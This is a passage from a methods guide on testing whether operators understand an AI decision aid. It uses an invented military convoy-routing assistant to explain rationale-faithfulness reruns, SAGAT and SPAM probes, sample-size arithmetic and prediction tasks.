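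Matton and colleagues automated the procedure. A second language model listed the concepts in each question, such as the candidates' ages, and rewrote the question with one concept changed or removed. The researchers defined a concept's effect as the distance between the model's answers to the original question and its answers to the changed ones. They measured that distance with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of answers have the same proportions and grows as the proportions move apart. When there are only two roads to choose between, a simple count of the answers is enough. The researchers then correlated these effects with how often the model's explanations implied that each concept mattered.

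The counts below are invented to show what an evaluator might find after running the convoy assistant 20 times on each version of the input.

| Change to the input | Runs recommending the northern road | Does the rationale mention it? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 of 20 | – |
| Same facts in different words | 19 of 20 | – |
| Northern road 25 km longer instead of shorter | 9 of 20 | Yes |
| Bridge too weak for the heaviest truck | 0 of 20 | Yes |
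| Three attacks on the northern road instead of none | 2 of 20 | Yes |
| Number of convoys on each road added | 20 of 20 | No |
| Southern road listed first | 12 of 20 | No |

Rewording the case changed the recommendation in about one run in 20, which gives a measure of the noise. Distance, the bridge and the attack reports all had much larger effects than that. Convoy numbers had no effect, which confirms the blind spot. Surprisingly, changing the order of the roads reversed the recommendation in 8 of 20 runs, although the order has nothing to do with the merits of either road. An officer who knew this could ask twice, with the roads in opposite orders.

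Cheah and colleagues classify such results by whether the change altered the decision and whether the rationale mentioned the changed input. A faithful rationale mentions every input that altered the decision and no others. The assistant's rationale meets this standard for the attack reports but fails it for the order of the roads. It would also fail if it cited something that had no effect, such as the weather, because otherwise a model could pass by mentioning everything.

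The evaluator can now ask questions with known answers, such as "Would the recommendation have changed if the assistant had known how many convoys used each road?", to which the answer is no. Inputs with a small effect are best left out. Even if 20 runs all give the same recommendation, the input could still change it in up to 14 per cent of runs, at 95 per cent confidence, so an evaluator would need many more runs to tell a weak influence from none.

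Herrewijnen and colleagues think the method in its usual form is unsuitable for language models. A language model's outputs vary from run to run, and even a missing comma can change an answer. A model may also ignore the input and rely on what it learned in training. Some models still label a review as positive or negative after researchers have deleted every word that expresses a feeling. Repeated runs and a reworded control deal with the variation. If the input made no difference, they don't show where the answer came from, but an operator would still benefit from knowing that the input didn't affect it.

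Changing one input at a time can also miss effects that depend on a combination of inputs. Distance might matter only when the attack counts are close, so the evaluator should change some inputs together. But the changed cases should stay fairly close to the original. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* describes a model that explains, by comparing weights, why a hummingbird is heavier than a pea. That explanation doesn't let a reader predict the model's answer to whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, because the answer depends on the weight the model assigns to a dollar bill. A convoy test that switched from roads to airdrops would likewise require operators to predict answers that depend on information the explanation didn't give.

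### Fixing the version and saving the outputs

A key is valid only for the system that produced it. Cheah and colleagues point out that an input that influences one model may be noise to another, so evaluators need to repeat the reruns for each new version. They can easily lose track of the version. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that its main runs requested the "latest" release of a model and did not log which version that was. A supplier can replace the model behind such a label at any time. An evaluator should record the exact version, its settings, its standing instructions and the data it could access.

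Outputs vary even when the version stays the same. In the same study, a language model graded 82 items twice and gave the same verdict on 71. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024) found inconsistent decisions after slight rewordings, and also at low temperature, a setting meant to make a model's output less random. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) tested several models on nuclear-policy scenarios. For one model, 78 per cent of the recommendations to take a nuclear option came from prompts that produced a non-nuclear recommendation on other runs.

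If twenty officers each queried the assistant live, some might see the northern road recommended and others the southern, and their scores would not be comparable. To avoid this, an evaluator can generate the recommendations and rationales in advance and show everyone the same saved text. This makes the test less realistic, because officers in the field can ask the assistant follow-up questions. The evaluator can also save answers to the most likely questions, or run a separate live session and keep a full log.

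### Choosing the cases

Roth, Klein and colleagues (2022), in *Methods and Measures to Evaluate Technologies that Influence Aviator Decision Making*, advise testers to use a range of realistic scenarios, including mentally demanding situations and edge cases. For the convoy assistant, these might be a night when the two roads are almost equally good, or one when half the reports are missing. The same reports should be missing for every participant. *WARBENCH* (2026), a benchmark of military decision-making by language models, removes 20, 40, 60 or 80 per cent of the sentences in a scenario and uses fixed random seeds so that every model loses the same sentences. The same procedure would work for human participants.

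The cases must also include enough system errors. If the assistant is wrong once in 50 recommendations, a random sample of 200 judgments would contain about four errors, which is too few to draw any conclusion from. Evaluators therefore have to seek out or plant wrong recommendations. Errors will then be more common in the test than in the field, so operators' overall percentage of correct decisions will be a poor estimate of their performance there. Evaluators should report the results for right and wrong recommendations separately.

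The errors should have different causes. If every wrong recommendation came from the system ignoring traffic, an officer who spotted the pattern would catch them all but might still miss an error caused by an out-of-date bridge limit. Some correct recommendations should look odd at first, so that officers can't succeed by rejecting whatever looks strange.

The arithmetic here and in later sections uses an invented example. Twenty logistics officers each judge ten recommendations from the convoy assistant, eight right and two wrong. Together they make 160 judgments of right recommendations and 40 of wrong ones.

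### Choosing the comparison groups

If those officers do well, the evaluator may want to know whether the assistant's rationales were the reason, which requires comparison groups. One group should work without AI, using the maps and reports the staff already has. A second should see only the recommendation, and a third the recommendation with its rationale. If the third group does best, the content of the rationales may have helped, or the extra text may simply have made the officers slow down and think. To separate these explanations, a fourth group should see the recommendation with a placeholder, a text of the same length that looks like a rationale but contains no reasons.

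A placeholder for the northern road might be a statement that the assistant compared the roads on distance, condition and security, weighed these against the convoy's needs, and found the northern road better overall. It sounds like a rationale, but the officer can't learn from it how the roads differ.

Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, divided 189 people equally into three groups and had them choose the best age for a series of imaginary people to claim Social Security, the American state pension. After each of ten practice cases, everyone saw the best answer. One group also read a real explanation, for example that a person with a long life ahead should file later to increase the monthly payments. Another read a placeholder explanation, for example that filing at 70 would produce the most benefits in the long run. The third read no explanation. All three groups then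 did ten new cases without help.

People who had read real explanations missed the best age by an average of 2.5 years, compared with 3.1 years for those given placeholders and 2.9 for those given no explanation. The real explanations were significantly better than the placeholders. Their advantage over no explanation may be modest, since it was significant for the bonus people earned for accuracy but not for the average error. The groups with real and placeholder explanations were equally satisfied with the AI agent. The researchers wrote the explanations themselves and made sure the real ones reflected how the pension calculator worked, whereas a language model's rationale may not reflect how the model works.

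Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, ran a similar comparison with explanations of energy forecasts. Having text to read raised confidence, whatever the text contained, but did not raise accuracy. Language models stood in for human readers, so the experiment is a better guide to running the comparison than to how operators would respond. Using a rationale from another case as the placeholder is risky, even if it saves work, because it could cite a bridge that isn't on the northern road, and an officer who noticed would have caught a false reason. Shymanski and colleagues treat false explanations as a separate condition, unsuitable as a baseline, and their empty restatements are the safer model for a military test.

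Each group needs different people, because officers who have read genuine rationales would bring what they learned about the assistant into another group. An evaluator with few officers can drop some groups, depending on the claim being tested. One group working as it would in the field is enough to show that operators reach a required standard. To show that the rationales improve understanding, the evaluator needs at least the group that sees real rationales and the group that sees placeholders.

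### People and working conditions

Most research on reliance has used people who are easy to recruit. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices. The experiments had about 309 participants on average, and about a third of the experiments simulated the AI instead of using a real system. The panel of three Brazilian pilots is at the other extreme. Novices are the wrong people to study, however precise the results from a large sample, and a tiny panel of experts provides very little evidence about operators.

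Expertise changes what a person can detect. Herrewijnen and colleagues give the example of a medical explanation full of technical terms, which a layperson may find convincing while a doctor sees that the reasoning is flawed. Experienced officers could also miss flaws, if they skim a rationale because the recommendation fits what they expect. Novices are useful for trying out the questions and finding ambiguous wording. For the test itself, the evaluator should recruit people who hold the job and have had the training that future users will get, and no more. This excludes officers who helped to develop the assistant, because they know more about it than future users will.

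The conditions should resemble the job as well. The convoy officer has a few minutes, a radio that keeps interrupting and other convoys to manage. An officer with half an hour in a quiet room might notice that the attack count ignores traffic, which would show that they can understand the recommendation, but not that they would on a working night. Testing a few people without time pressure is also worthwhile, because if they fail too, more time won't solve the problem.

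Green and colleagues at the Institute for Defense Analyses, an American defence research centre, explain why it is hard to test operators' understanding during a live exercise, where the pressure is real. Operational tests are supposed to be as realistic as possible, and stopping a mission to ask questions makes them less realistic and can be dangerous. In a free-play battle between two units, the testers may not know the correct answers either, because nobody controls where everyone goes.

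Green and colleagues propose adding short sessions to the operational test. Some participants leave the main exercise for a simulator or an "excursion", a simulation-based side exercise lasting less than a day. The missions are more constrained, so testers know the ground truth throughout and can pause to ask questions. The convoy scenario would fit easily into such a session. Green and colleagues also propose scoring the reports that soldiers already send in answer to their commander's most important questions, which requires no interruption. They stress that nobody has validated this measure. Even if valid, it would measure soldiers' knowledge of the situation, not of the assistant.

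### How many errors are enough

Suppose the 20 officers in the invented example catch 12 of the 40 wrong recommendations, or 30 per cent. If the 40 judgments are independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 18 to 45 per cent (using Wilson's formula, a standard one for proportions). The evaluator can conclude that officers like these miss more than half of such errors, but can't tell whether they catch a fifth or two-fifths of them.

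Proving that operators rarely miss an error takes more. Suppose an organisation wants evidence that they miss fewer than 5 per cent. If the true miss rate were exactly 5 per cent, the chance of seeing no misses in *n* errors would be 0.95 to the power *n*. This chance first drops below 5 per cent when *n* is 59:

0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048

So operators would have to catch 59 errors out of 59. If they missed one, the evaluator would need 93 errors to support the same claim. The example has only 40, so even if operators caught them all, the evaluator could claim only that the miss rate is below about 7 per cent.

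Comparisons between groups need large samples too. If officers with real rationales caught 20 of 40 errors and officers with placeholders caught 12 of 40, the gain would be 20 percentage points, but its 95 per cent interval would run from just below zero to about 40 points. The evaluator couldn't rule out that the rationales made no difference.

All of this assumes independent judgments, and two judgments by one person are not independent. An officer who doesn't know that the assistant ignores traffic will probably miss both errors that depend on it, so the second miss adds little information. Statisticians allow for this by calculating an effective sample size:

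effective number = *n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

Here *n* is the number of judgments, *m* is the number per person and *r* is the correlation between judgments by the same person. With 40 judgments, two per officer and a correlation of 0.5, the effective number is about 27, and the interval around 30 per cent widens to between 16 and 49 per cent. If each officer always caught both errors or missed both, *r* would be 1 and the 40 judgments would count as only 20 independent ones. Adding officers therefore narrows the interval more than adding cases for the same officers. Even if one officer judged 59 errors without a miss, that would not show how well the other nineteen catch errors.

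If all 20 officers judge the same two wrong recommendations, the evaluator learns a good deal about those two errors and little about any others. Lukassen and colleagues faced this problem because the same forecasts appeared under every condition. They used a mixed-effects model, a form of regression that can account for some cases being harder than others. A test with human operators must also account for some operators being better than others.

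The evaluator can also write 20 different errors and give each one to two officers. The average catch rate then covers a wider range of failures, but ranking the officers is no longer fair, because some will have had harder errors. To certify individuals, the evaluator should give everyone the same errors, and far more than two each.

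## Stopping the simulation to ask questions

An evaluator with an answer key must still decide when to ask the questions. After an exercise, operators know how it ended and have forgotten some of what they knew at the time. During the exercise, questions compete with the work for their attention. The Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) addresses both problems by freezing the simulation so that operators can answer questions while their understanding of the situation is still fresh.

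Endsley presented SAGAT in 1988 as a way to evaluate fighter cockpits. She argued that designers should aim above all to keep pilots aware of the situation, which helps them survive combat. Designers therefore needed an objective way to test whether a cockpit kept pilots aware. In reports for Northrop, an American aircraft maker, she used the technique to compare displays. Researchers soon adapted it for nuclear control rooms and air traffic control, and others now use it in hospitals and on building sites.

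### The procedure

Endsley's own instructions appear in *Experimental Analysis and Measurement of Situation Awareness*, the conference proceedings that Garland and Endsley (1995) edited. Moens and colleagues have since collected the recommendations in later protocols. Combined, they give these steps:

1. Testers write a bank of probes that covers perception, comprehension and projection. They take the topics from a goal-directed task analysis.
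2. They give operators three to five practice freezes, so that nobody loses marks for misunderstanding the format.
3. They pick the freeze times at random and keep them secret. The first comes at least three minutes into the scenario, when operators have had time to build up a picture, and the others follow at intervals of three to six minutes. Each scenario has at least two or three.
4. At the freeze, the simulation stops for everyone at once and the screens go blank. Operators may not talk to each other.
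5. Each operator answers 10 to 15 probes drawn at random from the bank. Those who are unsure should guess, because experienced people often act on sensible assumptions.
6. After two minutes at most, the testers bring back the displays and resume the scenario, even if some operators haven't finished.
7. The testers score each answer against the state of the simulation at the moment of the freeze. An unanswered probe counts as wrong. A probe that the operator never saw doesn't count.

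Testers keep the times unpredictable because people in earlier studies worked out when the freezes would come and prepared for them. They draw the probes at random for a similar reason. If every freeze included a probe about attacks, officers would watch the attack reports more closely and neglect something else, such as fuel. Their scores on attacks would rise only because they had shifted their attention.

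An answer can count as correct without being exact. In Endsley's example, a pilot gets credit for stating the aircraft's groundspeed to within 10 miles per hour. The convoy officer might get credit for any answer within 5 kilometres of the true distance.

Endsley reports that 30 to 60 answers to each probe have been enough to compare two designs when the same people used both. Twenty officers with three freezes each make 60 freezes in total. If each freeze uses 12 probes from a bank of 24, each probe comes up about 30 times, the bottom of her range. Twelve probes in two minutes leaves ten seconds for each, so they have to be short and preferably multiple-choice.

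### Six probes for the convoy assistant

Suppose the officer in the simulation is the captain from the earlier example, who drove the northern road last month but believes that the assistant takes traffic into account. The simulation takes the captain through the night of the convoy. The assistant has recommended the northern road, and the captain is reading its reasons while dealing with two other convoys. Eleven minutes into the scenario, the screen goes blank. The table gives six probes, two at each level.

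| Level | Subject | Probe | Correct answer | Captain's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Situation | How many convoys used the northern road in the past ten days? | None | None |
| Perception | Assistant | What period do the assistant's attack reports cover? | Ten days | Ten days |
| Comprehension | Situation | Why did the northern road have no attacks? | It had no traffic | It had no traffic |
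| Comprehension | Assistant | Does the assistant allow for the number of convoys when it compares attacks? | No | Yes |
| Projection | Situation | Is the risk of attack on the northern road tonight high or low? | High | High |
| Projection | Assistant | Road A had 3 attacks on 300 convoys. Road B had 2 on 20. They are otherwise alike. Which will the assistant recommend? | B | A |

The captain's score of four out of six overstates how well the captain understands the recommendation. The captain got all three probes about the situation right but only one of the three about the assistant, and that one required only reading the screen. The lieutenant, who knows the assistant's blind spots but missed the closure notice, would probably answer correctly about the assistant and incorrectly about the road. Moens and colleagues advise against combining scores across levels or freezes. Evaluators should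 also keep scores for the situation separate from scores for the system.

Six answers are too few to certify or fail the captain. Three of the probes have only two possible answers, so someone guessing would get each right half the time. There is also little evidence on how consistently SAGAT scores individuals. Moens and colleagues cite a study of nursing students in which Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how consistent a test's items are with one another, ranged from 0.37 to 0.72. Testers usually want at least 0.7. A low value is less worrying here than in a questionnaire, because a person can know about the bridge and not about the attacks, but it is still a reason to use many probes before ranking officers.

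Operators can also do well on some probes by always giving the same answer. Collier and Follesø, in Garland and Endsley's proceedings, describe a version for nuclear control rooms that corrects for this. They asked operators whether each of 35 measurements, such as the water level in a pressure vessel, had risen, fallen or stayed the same. They counted how often an operator reported a real change, missed one, correctly reported no change or raised a false alarm. They used these counts to calculate how well the operator told change from no change, separately from how ready the operator was to report a change. A convoy test could use the same scoring for a list of facts that might have changed since the assistant made its recommendation.

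### Probes about the system

Sanneman and Shah (2022), in *The Situation Awareness Framework for Explainable AI (SAFE-AI) and Human Factors Considerations*, applied the three levels to the behaviour of AI systems. Perception is knowing what the system did and what information it used. Comprehension is knowing why it did so, in terms of its goals. Projection is knowing what it will do next, what it would do in a similar case, or what would have to change for it to do something else. They treat this knowledge as one part of situation awareness, since the operator also has to know about the surroundings and the other people involved. They suggest measuring it with a test like SAGAT in which every probe is about the AI system.

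Their worked example shows how easily a tester can slip into asking about the situation instead of the AI's reasoning. A rover explores another planet for water while an engineer monitors its health. The sample probes cover the battery level, the power needed to reach the next location, and whether the battery will last through the work there. An engineer could answer all three from the rover's readings and some arithmetic, without knowing how the rover chooses where to go. To test understanding of the rover's decision-making, a tester might instead ask which of two kinds of rock it would visit first.

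Testers can check which kind of probe they have written by looking at where the correct answer comes from. In the table, the answers about convoys and closures come from the scenario, while the answer about how the assistant treats traffic comes from rerunning the assistant.

Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022) used probes of this kind to compare explanations in *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*. Forty-eight participants watched a person and an AI agent working together to build a house in the video game Minecraft. They watched for about ten minutes under each of three conditions: no explanation, a short phrase stating what the agent was doing, and a diagram of the decision rules it was following. Every two minutes the researchers stopped the game and asked three questions at each level. Explanations improved scores at the higher levels but made no significant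 difference to perception, probably because participants could already see both players' screens.

The pattern is a good sign, because an explanation should tell people something they can't see for themselves. But the freezes came at regular intervals, so participants could anticipate them, and some questions had only two possible answers. In a separate experiment, people worked with the agent instead of watching it. Explanations helped novices, but experts performed worse with them, apparently because the explanations didn't help them enough to make up for the attention needed to read them. Higher probe scores therefore don't guarantee better work.

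### Leaving the displays on

Testers can't use SAGAT where the task has to continue, as in most live exercises. The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) keeps the task running and the displays visible. The tester offers a question, which the operator can put off until a convenient moment, and records whether the answer was right and how long it took. SPAM is based on the idea that people who understand a situation either know the answer or know where to look for it. If one officer says within three seconds that the northern road reopened this evening, and another needs 25 seconds to find the notice, both are right but the first understands the situation better.

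Other real-time probes also leave the task running. The tester can work them into the scenario, for example by having a colleague play the depot commander and ask over the radio how many convoys came down the northern road this week. An officer would expect such a call, so it disturbs the exercise less than a tester asking the question in person.

The weakness of SPAM is that a slow answer may only mean that the officer is busy. Moens and colleagues report that SPAM scores correlate with workload. Letting officers postpone a question makes this worse, because if an officer is overwhelmed at 2 a.m. and takes the question at 2.10, the answer reflects the quieter moment. Some questions about recommendations also don't work because the displays stay visible. An officer who can see the rationale can read the three reasons aloud without understanding them. SPAM is better suited to questions that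 the screen doesn't answer, such as whether the assistant allows for traffic.

### How well the techniques detect differences

Endsley compared the techniques in a 2021 meta-analysis of 243 studies. For each technique she calculated sensitivity, the percentage of studies in which scores differed between conditions that should in theory produce different levels of awareness, such as two display designs. Sensitivity was 94 per cent for SAGAT, 73 per cent for real-time probes and 64 per cent for SPAM. Scores on both SAGAT and SPAM predicted performance.

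According to Moens and colleagues, the 94 per cent covers only the 64 studies that followed the procedure. It doesn't mean that SAGAT judges 94 operators in 100 correctly. Across all 152 SAGAT studies, sensitivity was 85.5 per cent, which implies about 80 per cent for the 88 that didn't follow the procedure. Some of those asked questions only at the end of a trial, used just one or two freezes, or combined all the answers into one score. An evaluator who takes such shortcuts should expect the lower figure, and anyone reading a report on a SAGAT evaluation should check how many freezes there were and whether the screens were blank.

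Even the lower figure may overstate how well the technique works, because testers write new probes for each system, and those in published studies are probably better than the ones a busy test team produces. Endsley, who invented SAGAT, also conducted the main reviews in its favour. Moens and colleagues think that having more than 200 studies by many researchers reduces the concern about bias but doesn't remove it. They found limited evidence for most other tools and recommend SAGAT as the best current practice. They also ask researchers to publish their probes so that others can judge them.

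### Memory, interruption and hints

Operators have to answer SAGAT's questions from memory because the screens are blank, so the technique might reward good memory rather than good understanding. Endsley's 1995 paper *Measurement of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* describes two experiments on the technique. After the screens had been blank for five or six minutes, much longer than a freeze should last, people could still report what they had known. Moens and colleagues also found no support for a link between SAGAT scores and working memory, the capacity to hold information in mind for a short time.

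This is a good answer to the worry that SAGAT merely picks out people with good memories, but a weaker one to the complaint that operators can safely leave some facts on the screen. An officer who doesn't remember the bridge's limit in tonnes, but would look it up before sending the trucks, can still decide safely. The tester can avoid penalising that officer by asking whether the heaviest truck can cross, since the decision depends on that.

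Freezes might also change how people perform. Endsley tested this with six former military fighter pilots, who flew 90 simulated missions against four computer-controlled aircraft. In a third of the missions, the pilots knew that the simulation would not be stopped. In another third they expected a possible stop but none came, and in the rest they expected one and it came. They shot down almost the same number of enemy aircraft in all three conditions. The pilots themselves were shot down slightly more often when they expected a stop that didn't come, but the difference was not statistically significant.

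The study had only six pilots, and its analysis treated their 90 missions as independent, so it could have missed a modest effect. Later evidence supports its result, though. Moens and colleagues cite a review in which none of 11 studies found that SAGAT harmed performance or raised workload, while 6 of 15 studies found such harm from SPAM. Operators have to answer SPAM questions while they keep working, whereas SAGAT freezes the simulation first, which may explain why SPAM caused harm in more studies even though it seems gentler.

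Some researchers still consider SAGAT intrusive. Paleja and colleagues ran their performance experiment separately so that freezes would not disturb it. Endsley's own precaution, which takes less work, is to run half the trials without freezes and compare performance with the other half.

A harder problem is that questions are also hints. If a tester asks an officer about the closure notice, the officer may look for it when the screens come back. Endsley suggests drawing questions from the whole bank, including topics that don't matter at that moment, so that the selection doesn't reveal which topics do. Moens and colleagues think it remains unclear whether asking questions alters the awareness that testers are trying to measure.

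Hints are more damaging when the probes concern the system. A tester can ask about a convoy's position repeatedly and learn something new, because it changes every few minutes, but the assistant's blind spot stays the same all night. An officer who has read "Does the assistant allow for the number of convoys?" may start to wonder and catch an error that would otherwise have gone through. It is safest to keep such probes for the last freeze, or to give them to officers who won't take part in any later test of whether they notice errors.

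### Whether situation awareness is one thing

Some critics doubt that these techniques measure anything real. In Garland and Endsley's proceedings, Billings called situation awareness an abstraction in researchers' minds and argued that nobody can measure an abstraction or use it to explain an error. It is circular to say that the officer chose the wrong road because of poor awareness, and then to treat the wrong choice as evidence that the awareness was poor. Billings did accept that researchers can assess what an operator knows about the relevant parts of a situation.

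Others object to treating awareness as something in one person's head. On this view, the convoy's safety depends on information spread across the officer, the engineers, the assistant and the notice board, and on whether it reaches the right place in time. Moens and colleagues also relay a warning that investigators can use "lost situation awareness" to blame whoever was on duty. In the lieutenant's case, a low score may result from where the engineers post their notices.

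Some evidence suggests that awareness has separate parts. In a study of six people, Collier and Follesø asked about the recent past, the present and the near future, and found no significant correlation between the scores for the three periods. The sample was tiny, but the result fits the advice to keep the scores separate. Researchers disagree about how much awareness matters for performance. Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2022) raise concerns that it may not capture the mental processes behind performance, while *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found a moderate positive association between awareness and performance.

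Most of this dispute is about the total score and what to call it. An evaluator can report that 14 of 20 officers knew engineers had closed the northern road, and that 5 of 20 knew the assistant ignores traffic. The accuracy of these counts doesn't depend on what situation awareness turns out to be, and a commander can learn more from them about what to fix than from an average.

### Physiological measures

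A sensor that recorded awareness continuously would avoid both the freezes and the questions. *Physiological Measurements of Situation Awareness* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) reviews studies that compared bodily signals with direct measures such as SAGAT and SPAM. Eye tracking is the most common method, but its results are mixed. Moens and colleagues cite ten studies that compared it with SAGAT or a variant, and four found a significant correlation for at least one eye measurement. Eye tracking also covers only perception. It can confirm that the officer looked at the closure notice, but not that the officer drew the right conclusion from it.

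Brain activity is a more promising signal. In *Physiological measurement of situation awareness*, Festa, Kim and colleagues (2025) had people do several monitoring and control tasks at once, at three levels of difficulty, and also monitor automation that did the work. They recorded electrical activity at the scalp (EEG) from 29 people and used light to measure blood oxygen in the brains of 24, with most participants in both groups. An EEG index of engagement predicted SAGAT scores even after the researchers controlled for workload, difficulty and performance. The blood-oxygen measure did not correlate with SAGAT scores.

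This is good evidence that EEG picks up something related to awareness, but it would not replace probes in a test of understanding, because an officer can be thinking hard and still wrongly believe that the assistant allows for traffic. EEG distinguished active work from monitoring with 76 per cent accuracy, and it may eventually help to show when operators in live exercises have stopped paying attention. In the same comparison, people scored about half as well on SAGAT when they only monitored the automation as when they did the work themselves.

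### Explanations on a self-driving car

*Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2026) combined most of these methods. The researchers, from MIT, Harvard and the self-driving car company Motional, wanted to know whether explanations improve a driver's mental model of the car.

The car's planner generates 146 possible paths, scores each for its resemblance to human driving and chooses the one with the highest score. The researchers replaced the last stage of the scoring with two new stages. The first estimates how strongly each path matches a short list of labelled concepts, such as "Approaching stopped vehicle" or "Close to cyclist". The second scores the path from those estimates alone. The dashboard shows the estimates for the chosen path as percentages, so the driver sees information that the planner used in its decision,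 which a rationale written by a language model does not guarantee. In simulation, the modified planner drove as well as the original, with differences of less than 1 per cent.

On a private track, a safety driver thought aloud while the car drove itself. Three surprising events occurred without the researchers planning them:

- The car kept stopping just before a zone for picking up and dropping off passengers. The driver blamed the zone, but the display indicated that the car was close to another vehicle. When the driver moved it away from the parked cars, it set off again.
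- The car stopped beside a traffic cone, and the driver blamed the cone. The display showed "Approaching stopped vehicle", although there was no vehicle. The team removed the cone and the car stopped in the same place.
- The car stopped safely for a cyclist every time, but the cyclist concept stayed below 1 per cent. The driver grew more cautious and began to engage self-driving at lower speeds. The planner, it turned out, received no information about cyclists, and a separate emergency system had been braking.

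With the cyclist, the car did the right thing every time, so a driver who judged by behaviour alone would have learned the wrong lesson. The phantom vehicle was not on the road, but the concept correctly explained why the car stopped. On test data, only 23 per cent of the reported concepts were really present, averaged across concepts. Drivers would therefore have been misled if they used the display to learn about their surroundings, but they would have learned when to take over if they used it to understand the planner.

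The first event, with the parked cars, is weaker evidence because the researchers used an alternative design in which the concepts ran alongside the planner and had no effect on its choice. The explanation predicted the car's behaviour well but did not help cause it.

The researchers then showed video of the three events to 9 Motional drivers and test staff and to 30 members of the public. Participants chose between two reasons for the car's behaviour, predicted what it would do if something changed (a counterfactual simulation), and stated how confident they were. Then they watched the same video with the explanation and answered again. Mental models improved for 8 of the 9 Motional participants and 27 of the 30 members of the public. In both groups, people whose choice of reason improved also tended to make better predictions. The researchers concluded that prediction can be used in place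 of a direct measure of the mental model, which helps because predictions are easier to score than beliefs.

These improvements are less impressive than they sound. The researchers counted participants as improved if they switched to the right reason, grew more confident in a right one, or grew less confident in a wrong one. Nobody answered the questions twice without an explanation, so some of the change may have come from seeing the video again.

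The last study had a proper comparison group and used SAGAT. The researchers collected new scenes on public roads in Las Vegas, recruited 100 people online and kept 99 of them. Fifty-one saw the explanations, and the other 48 saw a placeholder that gave the car's speed and steering. Everyone watched six clips in which the car behaved surprisingly and six in which it did not. After each clip, the screen went blank and they answered six two-option questions: four on perception, one on comprehension and one on projection.

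The table gives the difference between the groups in standard deviations (Cohen's *d*). A positive value means that people with explanations did better.

| Level | Surprising events | Unsurprising events |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 1.29 | 0.09 |
| Comprehension | 1.00 | −0.51 |
| Projection | 0.61 | −0.14 |

For surprising events, all three differences were significant. If scores follow a normal curve, a *d* of 1.29 means the average person with explanations scored higher than about 90 per cent of those without, and a *d* of 0.61 means higher than about 73 per cent. The smallest gain, in prediction, is the most informative because people had to apply the explanation to work out what the car would do in changed circumstances. The questions on perception and comprehension partly tested whether people had read the explanation, since it displayed what the planner had detected.

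Kenny and colleagues conclude that the explanations did no harm for unsurprising events, because no difference was significant, but this conclusion is too generous for comprehension. The *d* of −0.51 is a medium-sized difference in favour of the placeholder group. With groups of this size, its uncorrected 95 per cent interval runs from about −0.9 to −0.1, which excludes zero. The difference lost significance only after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. The correction is proper, but explanations may still confuse people when the car is behaving normally, which is most of the time.

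The use of recorded scenes also limits the study. For safety, a human drove the car in Las Vegas while the explanation software ran in the background. The researchers chose moments when the human's driving resembled what the planner would have done, so participants answered questions about a planner that was not controlling the car. Participants also only watched. In a 1995 discussion of recordings from a nuclear control room, Endsley warned that nobody knew how closely passive viewers' awareness matches that of people doing the task. Festa and colleagues have since found that the gap between monitoring and doing can be large. Participants could also expect the blank screen because it came after every clip.

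An evaluator adapting this design for convoy officers should keep the placeholder group and keep scoring surprising and ordinary cases separately, but the officers should be running the convoy when the screen goes blank.

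## Asking operators to predict what the system will say

During a freeze, an officer has about ten seconds for each probe, which leaves time for only one or two predictions of what the assistant will recommend. With two roads to choose from, a guess is right half the time. A separate session with dozens of cases gives a better measure and doesn't need a running simulation. It also tests an operator's mental model without asking the operator to describe it, because people who get better at explaining a system's behaviour also tend to get better at predicting it, as Kenny and colleagues found with the self-driving car.

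### Forward and counterfactual questions

In forward simulation, the operator predicts the output for a new case, for example:

> Roads C and D are equally long, and both can bear the heaviest truck. Last month, road C had 12 convoys and 1 attack, and road D had 600 convoys and 4 attacks. Which road will the assistant recommend?

The answer is C, which had fewer attacks, although D is much safer per convoy.

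In counterfactual simulation, the operator predicts the effect of a change to a case whose output is already known:

> The assistant recommended the northern road. Suppose its input had also stated that no convoys used that road in the past ten days and that sixty used the southern road. Which road would it have recommended?

The assistant would still have recommended the northern road, since adding convoy numbers made no difference in the reruns that produced the answer key. The captain believes that the assistant allows for traffic, and so would expect it to recommend a different road.

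In a forward question, the officer must not see the rationale for that case, because a rationale such as "road C had fewer attacks" gives the answer away. In a counterfactual question, the officer can read the rationale for the original recommendation, and the question tests how much they learned from it. About half of the counterfactual changes should alter the recommendation. If only two in ten did, an officer who always answered "no change" would score 80 per cent.

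With both formats, the instructions should state that the task is to predict the assistant's choice, not to choose the better road. The evaluator should withhold the correct answers until the session is over, since the officer would learn something about the assistant from each one.

### The officer who only knows the roads

Even with clear instructions, an operator can score well without knowing anything about the system. Suppose the assistant recommends the better road in 80 per cent of cases and the evaluator tests officers on a random sample of cases. An experienced officer who has never used the assistant, but can always tell which road is better, will score about 80 per cent by predicting the better road every time.

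The remedy is to choose cases so that the assistant is wrong in half of them. With only two roads, a wrong recommendation is always the worse road, so the same officer now fails to predict any of the assistant's errors and scores 50 per cent, no better than chance.

A good score on this balanced set does require some knowledge of the system. Let *e* be the share of cases in which the system is wrong, *R* the share of its right recommendations that the operator predicts, and *W* the share of its wrong recommendations that the operator predicts. Then:

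score = (1 − *e*) × *R* + *e* × *W*

If *e* is 0.5 and the operator scores 0.7, then 0.7 = 0.5*R* + 0.5*W*, so *W* = 1.4 − *R*. Since *R* can't be more than 1, *W* must be at least 0.4, which means the operator predicted at least 40 per cent of the system's errors. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, use the same reasoning to interpret scores from language models. On the random sample, where *e* is 0.2, an operator could score 0.7 without predicting any errors.

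A simple formula separates knowledge of the system from knowledge of the task:

system knowledge = *R* + *W* − 1

An operator who predicts every recommendation correctly scores 1. The officer who always names the better road scores 0, because *R* is 1 and *W* is 0. Less expert officers who just name the road they would choose also score 0. If they pick the better road 70 per cent of the time, they match 70 per cent of the assistant's right recommendations and, by mistake, 30 per cent of its wrong ones.

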